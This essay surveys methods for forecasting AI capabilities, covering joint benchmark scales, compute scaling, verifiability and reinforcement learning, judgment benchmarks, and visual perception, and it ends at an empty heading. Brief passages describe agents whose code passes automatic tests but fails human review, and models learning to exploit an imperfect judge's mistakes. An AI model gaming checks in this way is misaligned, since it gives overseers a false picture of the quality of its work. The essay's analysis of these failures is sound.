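A single benchmark makes a poor basis for a long trend because it usually saturates within a few years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by joining many benchmarks together. They give every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

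A model whose capability (C) equals a benchmark's difficulty (D) should score 50% on it. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that together best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, so the team set the difficulty of one old benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 has 2.09 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

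The best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. That much progress can raise scores a lot on one benchmark and barely change them on another. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50%, and a model 0.55 units better would score 84%. On one with the same slope and a difficulty of 1, the two models would score 99.3% and 99.9%, which would look like a plateau despite the same improvement in capability.

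Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 in October 2028. Ho and colleagues also found that capability closely tracks the logarithm of METR's time horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match), and they convert the forecast into a horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even this wide interval assumes that the trend continues, and they point out that the method doesn't account for what drives the trend.

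Converting a general benchmark score into a time horizon adds a further risk. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from a general score with those OpenAI and Google observed in their own work. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A general score can rise steadily and still be a poor predictor of how long a task an employee can delegate to AI.

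Joint scales don't remove the ceiling problem either, because the formula sends every benchmark's score toward 100%, whatever its real ceiling. They also give unreliable difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks, when nearly every model is still on the flat, early part of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated how difficult the newest benchmarks are.

The measured rate can also depend on which developers' models are included in the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of a joint index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that this index had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate. The figure was 1.4 times when models from all developers were included. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores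 may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

### Forecasting a benchmark in two steps

A general score can also help forecast results on a single benchmark. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) first fitted a straight line to predict a general score from release date, then an S-curve to predict the benchmark score from the general score. The advantage is that the second step can use every model with a score on the benchmark, including the many that never set a record.

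They tried two general scores. One was a model's Elo rating on Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers. Elo ratings come from chess and depend on who beats whom. The other was the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, a weighted sum of each model's scores with weights chosen to capture as much of the variation between models as possible.

Pimpale and colleagues compared the methods using 38 models with scores on six benchmarks. They fitted each method on the older models and used it to predict the newer models' scores. The table shows the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points.

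| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through the Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| Through the principal component | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The extra step helped in three of the four cases and made the fourth much worse. Some of the test periods lasted only about two months, so these errors are weak evidence of how accurate a two-year forecast would be.

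Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, by predicting Elo from release date and the score from Elo. For early 2026 they forecast 55% with a simple scaffold and 85% with the best public ones (the paper's abstract gives 54% and 87%). The gap between the forecasts reflects how much scaffolds mattered at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

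In November 2025 Anthropic reported a score of 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5. This was far above the lower forecast, though that comparison is rough because Pimpale and colleagues stopped each run after 50 messages. It was about four points below the higher forecast, a good result for a method based on so little data. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the method did not account for reasoning models, but the higher one was slightly too high. One possible reason is that they assumed a maximum score of 100%, which is probably too high given the benchmark's faulty tests.

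### What training compute predicts

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines what score a developer can expect to reach with a given amount of compute. The researchers combined results on six benchmarks for about 5,000 existing models with results for about 2,000 that they tested themselves. Almost all are open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further, so a single base model may have hundreds of versions with very different scores. The researchers therefore estimated the score that only 2% of models with the same compute exceed, rather than the average score. They modeled this score as an S-curve in the logarithm of compute and estimated the curve's ceiling from the data.

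At 10^24 calculations, the boundary was 83% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the boundaries lasted by dividing the models into four periods, the last ending in March 2025. They fitted a boundary to the models from one period and checked it against models from the next. If a boundary holds, 98% of the newer models should score at or below it. On four benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of reasoning puzzle, the actual share was within two percentage points of 98%.

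That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the share can't exceed 100%, so a boundary that was far too high would also miss by only two points. A second measure, which accounts for how far scores lie from the boundary, was also stable and is better evidence. But the periods were mostly three months long, and the check covered only amounts of compute that had already appeared in the earlier period. It shows that the old relationship between compute and scores still held for new models within that range, but not what a much larger model would score.

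Mathematics was the main exception. Newer models beat the old boundary more often than expected, so the score achievable with a given amount of compute rose over time. The likely reason is the training that follows pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Models that had only been pretrained were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, but far below it on MATH. Later training could therefore add much more on MATH, and the methods for that training were improving quickly. Leaked test questions could have produced a similar pattern, but Zhang and colleagues found no clear evidence of inflated scores among frontier models on the 2025 AIME contest.

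A forecaster who relied on compute alone would therefore have predicted progress in knowledge well but underestimated it in mathematics, where AI later made some of its largest gains.

Compute can be used to predict pretraining performance more reliably than the skills people care about. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier finding that as few as 39% of tasks improve in a regular way as models grow. They also show that predicting even pretraining performance takes care. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of training settings for each model size, they found no reliable trend in how well the models predicted text, but with 256 they found an accurate one.

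### One general ability or several

Joint scales and two-step forecasts both assume that a single number captures most of what matters about a model. If so, a forecaster can use the general trend to predict a skill that few people have tested. If models instead have several abilities that improve separately, each needs its own forecast.

A model that is better at science questions is usually better at coding too, and there is good evidence that one common factor explains most of the variation in benchmark scores. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Yangjun Ruan and colleagues in which the first principal component accounted for about 80% of the variance. Ho and colleagues give each model a single capability number, which reproduces scores fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

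A common factor that accounts for 80% of the variance in models' scores on a benchmark can still leave large errors in predicting a particular skill. If those scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the variation the factor leaves unexplained has a standard deviation of about nine points. For the office that wants AI to read charts, a score nine points lower than expected could determine whether the model is good enough to use.

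It is also unclear what the common factor is. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so scores from a mix of small and large models will show a strong common factor even if the underlying skills are largely unrelated. Similarly, height and vocabulary rise together in children because both increase with age, though neither causes the other. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) finds that the dominant factor in a large set of results from open models appears to be a proxy for size.

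Kearns proposes a statistical model in which an AI system's size influences several separate capabilities, and those capabilities, plus some measurement error, produce its benchmark scores. This model predicted results on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the approach of Ruan and colleagues did. This is the most direct evidence for several capabilities, because the extra detail helped predict results on new benchmarks, not only describe those used in the fitting. It is uncertain how far the finding applies to today's frontier systems, because they come from a few companies that train them in different ways and rarely disclose their size.

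Differences between companies' models also suggest that benchmarks measure more than one ability. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general scores predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which involves pictures. Several of Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. They take this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google aim for different strengths. Changes over time can also differ between benchmarks. Reasoning models sped up progress in mathematics and software but did not change the trend on WeirdML.

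Both sides can be right because they address different questions. The common factor is a reasonable guide to a new model's average performance across many benchmarks, but performance on the one task someone depends on is harder to predict. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which David Owen could predict average performance over a large collection of tasks but not performance on individual ones.

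The common factor leaves out how far a particular skill lags behind general capability, as in the example of the chart-reading office. Suppose the best model reads 60% of charts correctly, although its general score suggests 80%. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, another year of general progress at 0.55 units would raise the expected score from 80% to 92%. The same general progress is consistent with three different results for chart reading. Accuracy reaches 82% if chart reading improves at the general pace but stays equally far behind on the underlying scale, reaches 92% if it catches up completely, and may stay at 60% if nobody works on it.

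The office can learn more by running its own charts through the last three or four models and comparing each result with the one predicted from that model's general score. If the gap is shrinking, that is a reason to wait for the next model. If it is growing, faster progress on other tasks won't help much. Three or four results are too few to reveal a ceiling, so the office would also need to find out why chart reading lags.

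## Why some capabilities improve faster than others

The most common explanation for uneven progress is that AI improves fastest at verifiable tasks, whose results someone can check quickly, cheaply and accurately. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with the gains in coding and mathematics, and adds that it is harder to apply where success is less well defined.

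### One training step on two tasks

Suppose a developer is training a model to count the positive whole numbers below 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The answer is 400. The model writes eight solutions, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. Three reach 400, and the other five reach wrong answers such as 301, which comes from subtracting the multiples of 10 twice.

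A short program compares each final answer with 400 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The average reward is 3/8, or 0.375. One common method then weights each solution by its reward minus the average, which is +0.625 for the three correct solutions and −0.375 for the five wrong ones. The training software slightly adjusts the numbers that make up the model, so that the text of the correct solutions becomes more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely. It then moves on to the next problem.

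If all eight solutions had been right, or all eight had been wrong, every reward would have equaled the average and the model would have learned nothing. Developers therefore need a large supply of problems that the model solves only some of the time. They can find these problems by trial and error, because each check takes almost no compute.

Now suppose the task is to advise a bakery chain on whether to expand to a second city or sell through supermarkets. The model can write eight plans as easily as eight solutions, and the final adjustment would work the same way, but there is no quick way to calculate the reward in between. To compare the plans, the chain would have to follow each one for a couple of years, and it can follow only one. Even then, the outcome would be weak evidence because it depends partly on luck. If a good plan succeeds 60% of the time and a poor one 40%, roughly 100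 chains would have to try each plan before anyone could reliably tell which was better.

The developer could pay experts to score the plans instead. If an expert charges $150 an hour and spends half an hour on each plan, scoring eight plans costs $600, and doing this for 10,000 questions costs $6 million. Experts also disagree, and they can only judge whether a plan looks likely to work. Training on their scores could make the model write more convincing plans without making them better. A second AI model could score the plans for much less, but training on its scores would have the same problem.

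### What makes a task verifiable

Some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. By contrast, a scientific hypothesis can take a minute to propose and years to test. In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei called this difference "asymmetry of verification". His "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and that AI will eventually master every task that is both solvable and easy to verify.

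*凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (NOTA6, 2026), a Chinese summary of Wei's post, lists Wei's five conditions for easy verification: the task has an objectively right answer, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check's result closely tracks the answer's real quality, and the reward ranks answers instead of only passing or failing them. Ranking matters most on very hard tasks, where all of, say, eight attempts may fail and only partial credit can separate the better from the worse.

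The speed, cost, accuracy and number of the checks matter most to a forecaster. The figures below are rough and meant only to show how widely tasks differ.

| Task | Time per check | Cost per check | What the check can miss | Checks available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problem with an answer key | Under a second | Almost nothing | Bad reasoning that reaches the right answer | Millions |
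| Software repair with automatic tests | Seconds to minutes | Cents | Faults that the tests don't cover | Millions |
| Legal memo that a lawyer grades | An hour | Hundreds of dollars | Points on which lawyers disagree | Thousands |
| Business strategy that a company tries out | Years | The cost of running the business | The effect of luck | One per company |

Training can reinforce mistakes when the tests that determine the reward are inaccurate. Suppose a model repairs software correctly 20% of the time, and the tests accept every correct repair but also 10% of the wrong ones. The tests then accept 28% of all repairs, and two in seven of the accepted repairs are wrong. Training rewards these too, which makes them more likely. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) found that code from agents often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons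 of Frontier AI Models* also notes that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

People can make a task easier to verify by preparing for it. Wei's examples include writing an answer key for a mathematics contest and a thorough set of tests for a program. The simulated booking system in the travel forecast would make rebooking easier to verify, and a developer could use it to train a model as well as to test one. A capability that lags because nobody can check it could therefore improve faster soon after someone builds a good checker.

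### Whether gains carry over

Training on tasks that developers can check may also improve a model at tasks they can't, such as advising a bakery chain. A model that learns to break a mathematics problem into steps and look for its own mistakes may do the same when it writes a business plan. How much of the gain carries over is disputed. If none did, AI's advice to the bakery chain would stay about as good as it is now.

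The philosopher Toby Ord holds that gains carry over only partly to tasks that cannot be checked, so performance on those tasks may level off lower. Anthropic's 2026 account of its own models shows varied skills rising together, which suggests that gains carry over more fully. But the skills would also rise together if Anthropic had trained its models on each one separately, so the pattern alone isn't enough to settle the question.

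Benjamin Todd (2026) argues in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress* that people who expect judgment and taste to hold AI back are confusing weaker performance with slower improvement. Todd estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are harder to verify. Verifiability is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work on these tasks but take longer, and skills from easier tasks also carry over. Todd allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but thinks even these are probably improving fast.

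Ord and Todd can agree that AI is worse at hard-to-check tasks today and that it is getting better at them. They disagree about whether the improvement will stop early. A few years of rising scores can show that AI is improving at these tasks, but not whether it will eventually do them as well as easy-to-check tasks or level off below that.

Benchmarks also give an incomplete picture of which capabilities improve slowly. Todd looked for tasks on which AI was not improving rapidly and found few candidates. But a benchmark needs some way to score results, so a search of benchmarks will miss the tasks that are hardest to check.

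### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from METR's latest tests of skills relevant to AI research, including some tasks that call for judgment. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. Yet they rated some newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar," while models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar."

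Both findings can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough to use. In that case, the level is still low but has risen noticeably in a year. The evidence for a trend is thin because it consists of verbal ratings from one organization's staff at two points in time. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Earlier METR tests show the same unevenness within one model. In June 2026, METR (2026) found that Claude Mythos 5 completed some software tasks that no public model it had previously tested could do. But on an open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. METR (2026) called the later Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1, but only "on verifiable tasks."

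METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. This result probably overlaps with LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a benchmark from the nonprofit Redwood Research, because METR (2026) lists LMCA among the five tasks it used to test Opus 5.5. Forecasters should therefore be careful not to count the two as separate evidence.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld et al., 2026) describes LMCA, a benchmark made up of 560 texts that each take a position on a subject such as decision theory, philosophy or the risks of AI, and 1,461 arguments against those positions. Experts and models both rate the arguments. According to Epoch AI, a model's score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The benchmark therefore measures how well models judge arguments against a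 philosophical position, without anyone having to decide whether the position is true.

Experts' ratings are noisy, so Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85. If so, noise accounts for around 28% of the variation in the ratings (1 − 0.85²). In August 2026, the best models were well below 85, but their scores had been rising steadily. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that LMCA would begin to saturate in about a year. Todd extends the trend since 2023 and finds that models would match human experts in the first half of 2028. The two forecasts could both be right, because a benchmark can begin to saturate before models reach its ceiling.

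LMCA is the best evidence here that a hard-to-check skill is improving, because it has many items, a numerical score and several years of results. Its main weakness is that one researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the arguments. Other researchers also rated some of them, and they agreed with one another much more than models agreed with them, so the ratings are not just one person's taste. But a high score still means that a model agrees with a small group of people who think about these subjects in similar ways. A correlation also ignores any constant error, so a model that rated every argument 20 points too high would not score any lower. Finally, LMCA tests whether models can judge arguments, which is easier to score than what most users would want, which is for models to produce good ones.

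Cooper and colleagues built two other benchmarks that help separate verifiability from subject matter. DTBench has 407 multiple-choice questions about decision theory, with definite answers that experts have confirmed. Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right, but models still judge arguments in this field worse than experts do. That fits the verifiability explanation, though multiple-choice questions may simply be easier.

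The other benchmark, ACCoRD, fits it less well. It tests whether a model's beliefs are consistent, for example whether the model ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. A computer can check this without knowing the right answer to either question, yet the best models still score well below the ceiling. Developers may not have trained for this consistency, or it may be difficult for some other reason.

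A model that judges arguments well could also be used in training. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning, a short round of extra training, improves a model's ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning, and proposes using such models to supply rewards. This would give developers a fast and cheap way to check conceptual reasoning, which they now lack. The main weakness would be the judge's accuracy, since a model trained on an imperfect judge's rewards can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

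### Research taste and legal work

Research taste is the ability to pick promising problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. People often say that AI lacks this skill, and two ways of measuring it give quite different impressions.

Todd cites TastEval, a benchmark in which a model designs experiments to answer questions such as how best to fine-tune another model for a particular task. A model with better taste chooses more efficient experiments and needs less computation to reach the same performance. Scores began rising faster around the start of 2026. However, a computer can measure both the performance and the computation, so TastEval covers a part of research taste that is fairly easy to verify. A model could do well on it and still be bad at deciding which problems are worth working on.

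*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether a model can predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers preferred. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% agreement among the researchers themselves. The test used only 92 pairs, so the margin of error on Fable 5's score is about ten points either way, and the model may have done little better than guessing.

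The 77% probably overstates how much researchers agree in general, because the team let them discuss their disagreements and kept only judgments they felt strongly about. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version of *TASTE* objected that the researchers seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, while the model wrote out little reasoning and could not search the web. More time might have improved the judgments of both. A model that agrees with experts can still be wrong, because experts can share a mistaken preference. An earlier benchmark, in *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste*, used citations instead of expert opinion to estimate how valuable research turned out to be, but papers also attract citations because their topic is fashionable.

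Harvey LAB is a benchmark of realistic legal tasks for agents. Todd reports that GPT-5.4 completed none of them in March 2026, and that GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Some of the gain could come from changes to the test, because the March figure is from a page for the first version of the benchmark and the November figure is from the page for the current one.

Even on an unchanged benchmark, a jump from zero could reflect steady improvement in the underlying skill. Suppose a legal task has 20 requirements and counts as complete only if the agent meets all of them. An agent that meets each requirement 80% of the time, independently, will complete about 1% of tasks. If that rate rises to 91%, it will complete about 15%. For a law firm, it matters more that an agent with a 16% success rate fails about five tasks in six, and that a lawyer would have to find out which ones.

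Todd also cites sales figures. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, and books that are more than a quarter AI-generated account for about 10% of book revenue. These figures are weak evidence that AI is getting better at legal judgment or fiction, because buyers can find a product worth the price simply because the price is low.

Records from real work are more informative. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Some of this rise may not be improvement, because researchers may have given agents different kinds of work in October than in March. Naam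 reads OpenAI's data more pessimistically, because the length of task that agents could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than extrapolations from benchmarks had predicted. Both readings are consistent with benchmark gains carrying over partly to messy real work, where performance is improving quickly but more slowly than on the tests.

Together, the results make it likely that hard-to-check skills are improving. Todd's estimate that they lag easy-to-check skills by a couple of years is plausible, but much less evidence supports it. Measuring the lag would require knowing when AI reached the same human standard on an easy-to-check skill and on a hard-to-check one, and for conceptual arguments the second date is itself a forecast.

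### Causes other than verifiability

AI models have improved slowly at some tasks that are easy to check. In November 2026, leading models still miscounted the mugs without steam in a picture, though the question has one exact answer. At OpenAI, agents do much worse at writing code to run finished models than at monitoring training runs, even though a computer can test whether the code works and how fast it runs.

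Training data is one likely reason for such exceptions. Cooper and colleagues say that current AI training depends on two things, abundant data and reliable feedback. Models first learn by predicting text, so they have an advantage in skills that people have written about at length. Mathematicians publish their proofs and programmers share their code, but companies rarely publish the discussions in which they chose a strategy, and business books tend to describe the strategies that worked. Training data may also include little code that depends on a company's private systems, which could partly explain OpenAI's low figure. The evidence is mostly indirect, because developers seldom disclose what they train on.

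The cost of running a capability can also hold it back. For example, reading very long inputs and making many attempts at one task are both expensive. Extra attempts are much more useful when someone can check them. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time and its tries are independent, 20 tries will include at least one correct answer 88% of the time. A perfect checker would find that answer, making the system right 88% of the time, but without a checker the user has little idea which of the 20 answers to trust. Verifiability can therefore speed up progress in use as well as in training.

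Progress also depends on which skills developers choose to work on. *How to game the METR plot* argues that these choices can shape what looks like a general trend. METR's time horizons relied partly on a set of tasks with publicly listed topics, and only six of the tasks in use took people two to four hours. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed none of them. Anthropic may have avoided training the model in cybersecurity for safety reasons, though this is the post author's guess. With so few tasks, a developer could lengthen its model's time horizon by training on such contests.

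A skill can also get worse from one model to the next. Todd describes steady progress in creative writing, measured by votes between pairs of AI-written texts, except for a brief decline when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8.

These causes are hard to separate because they tend to occur together. Code is easy to test, plentiful in training data and valuable to customers, and AI developers need it themselves. Fast progress in coding is therefore consistent with any of the explanations. Comparisons that hold most things constant, such as the one between DTBench and LMCA, are more informative, but few exist.

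### Questions to ask about a capability

A forecaster can ask the following questions about any capability:

- Has it improved over the last few models? This is the most direct evidence for the next year or so, especially if the test resembles the work in question. It reveals little about the ceiling.
- Can someone check results quickly, cheaply, accurately and in large numbers? A yes is a good reason to expect fast progress, with strong support from mathematics and coding, though picture reading shows that there are exceptions. A no is a reason to expect a lower level today, but only weak evidence of a coming plateau.
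- Could someone build a checker? A simulator or a good set of tests would remove one obstacle to training. The mechanism is well understood, but predicting when somebody will build one is mostly guesswork.
- Do many recorded examples of good work exist? This probably matters a great deal, though secrecy about training data makes it hard to measure how much.
- Do developers have a reason to work on it? Paying customers and prominent benchmarks are visible signs of one. The support comes mainly from individual cases and from what is known about how companies behave.
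- Would it be affordable to run? Anyone can calculate this at today's prices, but the answer can change quickly if prices fall.

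## Reasoning and visual perception

AI now solves nearly all of a set of mathematics problems written to be extremely hard, but the best published score for reading clocks is still well below a person's. This gap exists even though both tasks can have one right answer that a computer can check instantly, which should make both easy to train for.

### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level math problems whose authors know the answers. Most of the problems are secret, so models are allowed to search the web for useful papers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. GPT-5 Pro reached 13% that fall, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro had reached 38% by about March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.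 In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for the model of that name, which Vellum, an AI software company, lists more exactly as 97.6%. The main scores leave out two public problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, so 97.6% means 40 of 41 problems.

Epoch AI revised the tier between the last two scores, so some of the rise may come from better questions. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% was 18 of the 48 private problems in the old version. If it had also found the true answer to all 12 problems that Epoch AI later corrected, and had failed all 7 later removed, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%, on the revised version. Even under this extreme assumption, the gain would be 24 points in about six months.

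OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the old private problems, which could have inflated its models' scores. GPT-5.4 Pro's results showed no sign of this, since it solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld.

Tier 4 has now saturated, but there are plenty of harder problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) collected 68 conjectures still open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean, with a budget of $300 each. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of them (3%).

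ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn something new. It consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by experimenting. The score depends on how many actions a model needs to complete each level, compared with the number people need (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A model gets nothing for a level it never completes and little for one it completes by trying everything.

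*GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* (ddxgz) gives lower scores for the next models, 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 7.8%, according to *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* (The Decoder), and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports November scores of 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Claude Fable 5.2.

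All of these scores come from the standard setup, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. An adapted setup for OpenAI's models also preserves their hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets long. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapted setup. The standard setup is better for comparing models from different companies, while the adapted one is closer to what a customer using OpenAI's own tools would get.

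ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in the adapted setup the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had expected that AI would still need more exploration than people even after it could complete the games. It also cautions that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most real work.

### What longer thinking contributed

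Writing out intermediate steps lets a reasoning model break up a problem, notice mistakes and start again. Users can often set how much reasoning a model does. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at several reasoning settings, and the table shows most of the results.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
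| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the standard setup, raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points, although the model oddly did better with no reasoning than with a little. The increase also cut the cost of the run from $38,166 to $26,098, probably because the model wasted fewer moves. In the adapted setup, effort hardly mattered, though scores were so close to 100% that there was little room for a difference. Still, the model scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off, which suggests that remembering earlier work mattered more than thinking longer about each move.

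Newer models also need less written reasoning than older ones did. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that the model's 50% time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes when it had to answer without writing out any steps. The estimate is rough because the model had nearly saturated the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that time horizons without written reasoning could pass 7 minutes by 2028. This improvement is separate from the gains from longer reasoning, so a forecaster who credited all recent progress to longer reasoning, and expected it to end when that became too expensive, would have missed it.

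### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues started with widely shared social media posts about AI models making silly mistakes. They sorted the mistakes into 23 basic skills and wrote new questions for each. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise, would make a model's failure look absurd, and had caused at least one of five models to fail at least once in four tries. They then wrote four variants of each question, and each variant also had to make some model fail.

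This produced 315 groups of questions. Four people tried the original question in each group without a calculator or the internet. The team dropped 64 groups in which fewer than three people answered correctly. An audit removed another 115, mostly for ambiguity or wrong answers. The team then cut one variant from each remaining group, leaving 136 groups of four, or 544 questions.

The top five models get 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. Their average falls to 85.8% when a group of four questions counts only if the model answers each one correctly four times. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on one try, so the best models now make fewer single-try mistakes than unaided people on a test of things people find easy. Nobody measured how often a person would get all sixteen answers in a group right.

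Most of the remaining mistakes involve pictures. Kelly and colleagues used an AI model to classify the wrong answers from 18 models, and it classified 73% of them as errors of visual perception. A second model classified 72% that way. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). But 58% of the questions include a picture, so those questions would account for more than half of the errors even if they were no harder than the text-only ones.

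The two skills differ more clearly in how much they gain from longer thinking. On Gemini 4 Carbon, raising the effort from low to high increased the strict sixteen-answer score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on picture reading. Across all 18 models, the average gain was 28.5 points on following awkward constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen got worse at reading pictures with longer thinking, falling from 62.1% to 47.9%. The office that wants AI to read charts would probably gain little by paying for more thinking, since the average gain on charts and graphs was 5 points.

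One likely reason is that a model converts a picture into numbers before it starts to reason. If that conversion loses a detail, such as which of two overlapping keys is in front, the model can't recover it by reasoning for longer. Tools that crop or enlarge the picture let the model look again, but they don't always help. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test on scientific images that provides such tools, Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored about the same, 60% against 59%.

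### Reading clocks

ClockBench shows models 180 designs of analog clock and asks about the time. When the benchmark launched in September 2025, the best model read 13.3% of the clocks correctly. Stanford HAI gives a best score of 50.6% in March 2026, compared with about 90% for people. When models were wrong, their median error was between one and three hours, while people's was three minutes. *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (Illingworth, September 2026) gives the newest figure, 66.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

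Extra thinking doesn't seem to have caused this improvement either. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8% and GPT-5 with high reasoning effort scored 11.1%. Alibaba's Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4% in its ordinary version and 14.4% in its thinking version. These pairs differ in both training and thinking time, so they don't prove that thinking lowers scores.

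A large supply of examples is not enough either. A program can draw unlimited clocks and label each with the right time, but models trained on 5,000 artificial clock images improved only on familiar styles in a 2025 study by Fu and colleagues, according to Stanford HAI. They still failed on photographs and on clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. *How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* traces one difficulty to the hour hand, which is too short to reach the numbers. Models read a pointer almost perfectly when its tip touches the labels, but often misread it when they have to extend its line to reach them. The same problem could affect pressure gauges and speedometers.

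### A plateau or a lag?

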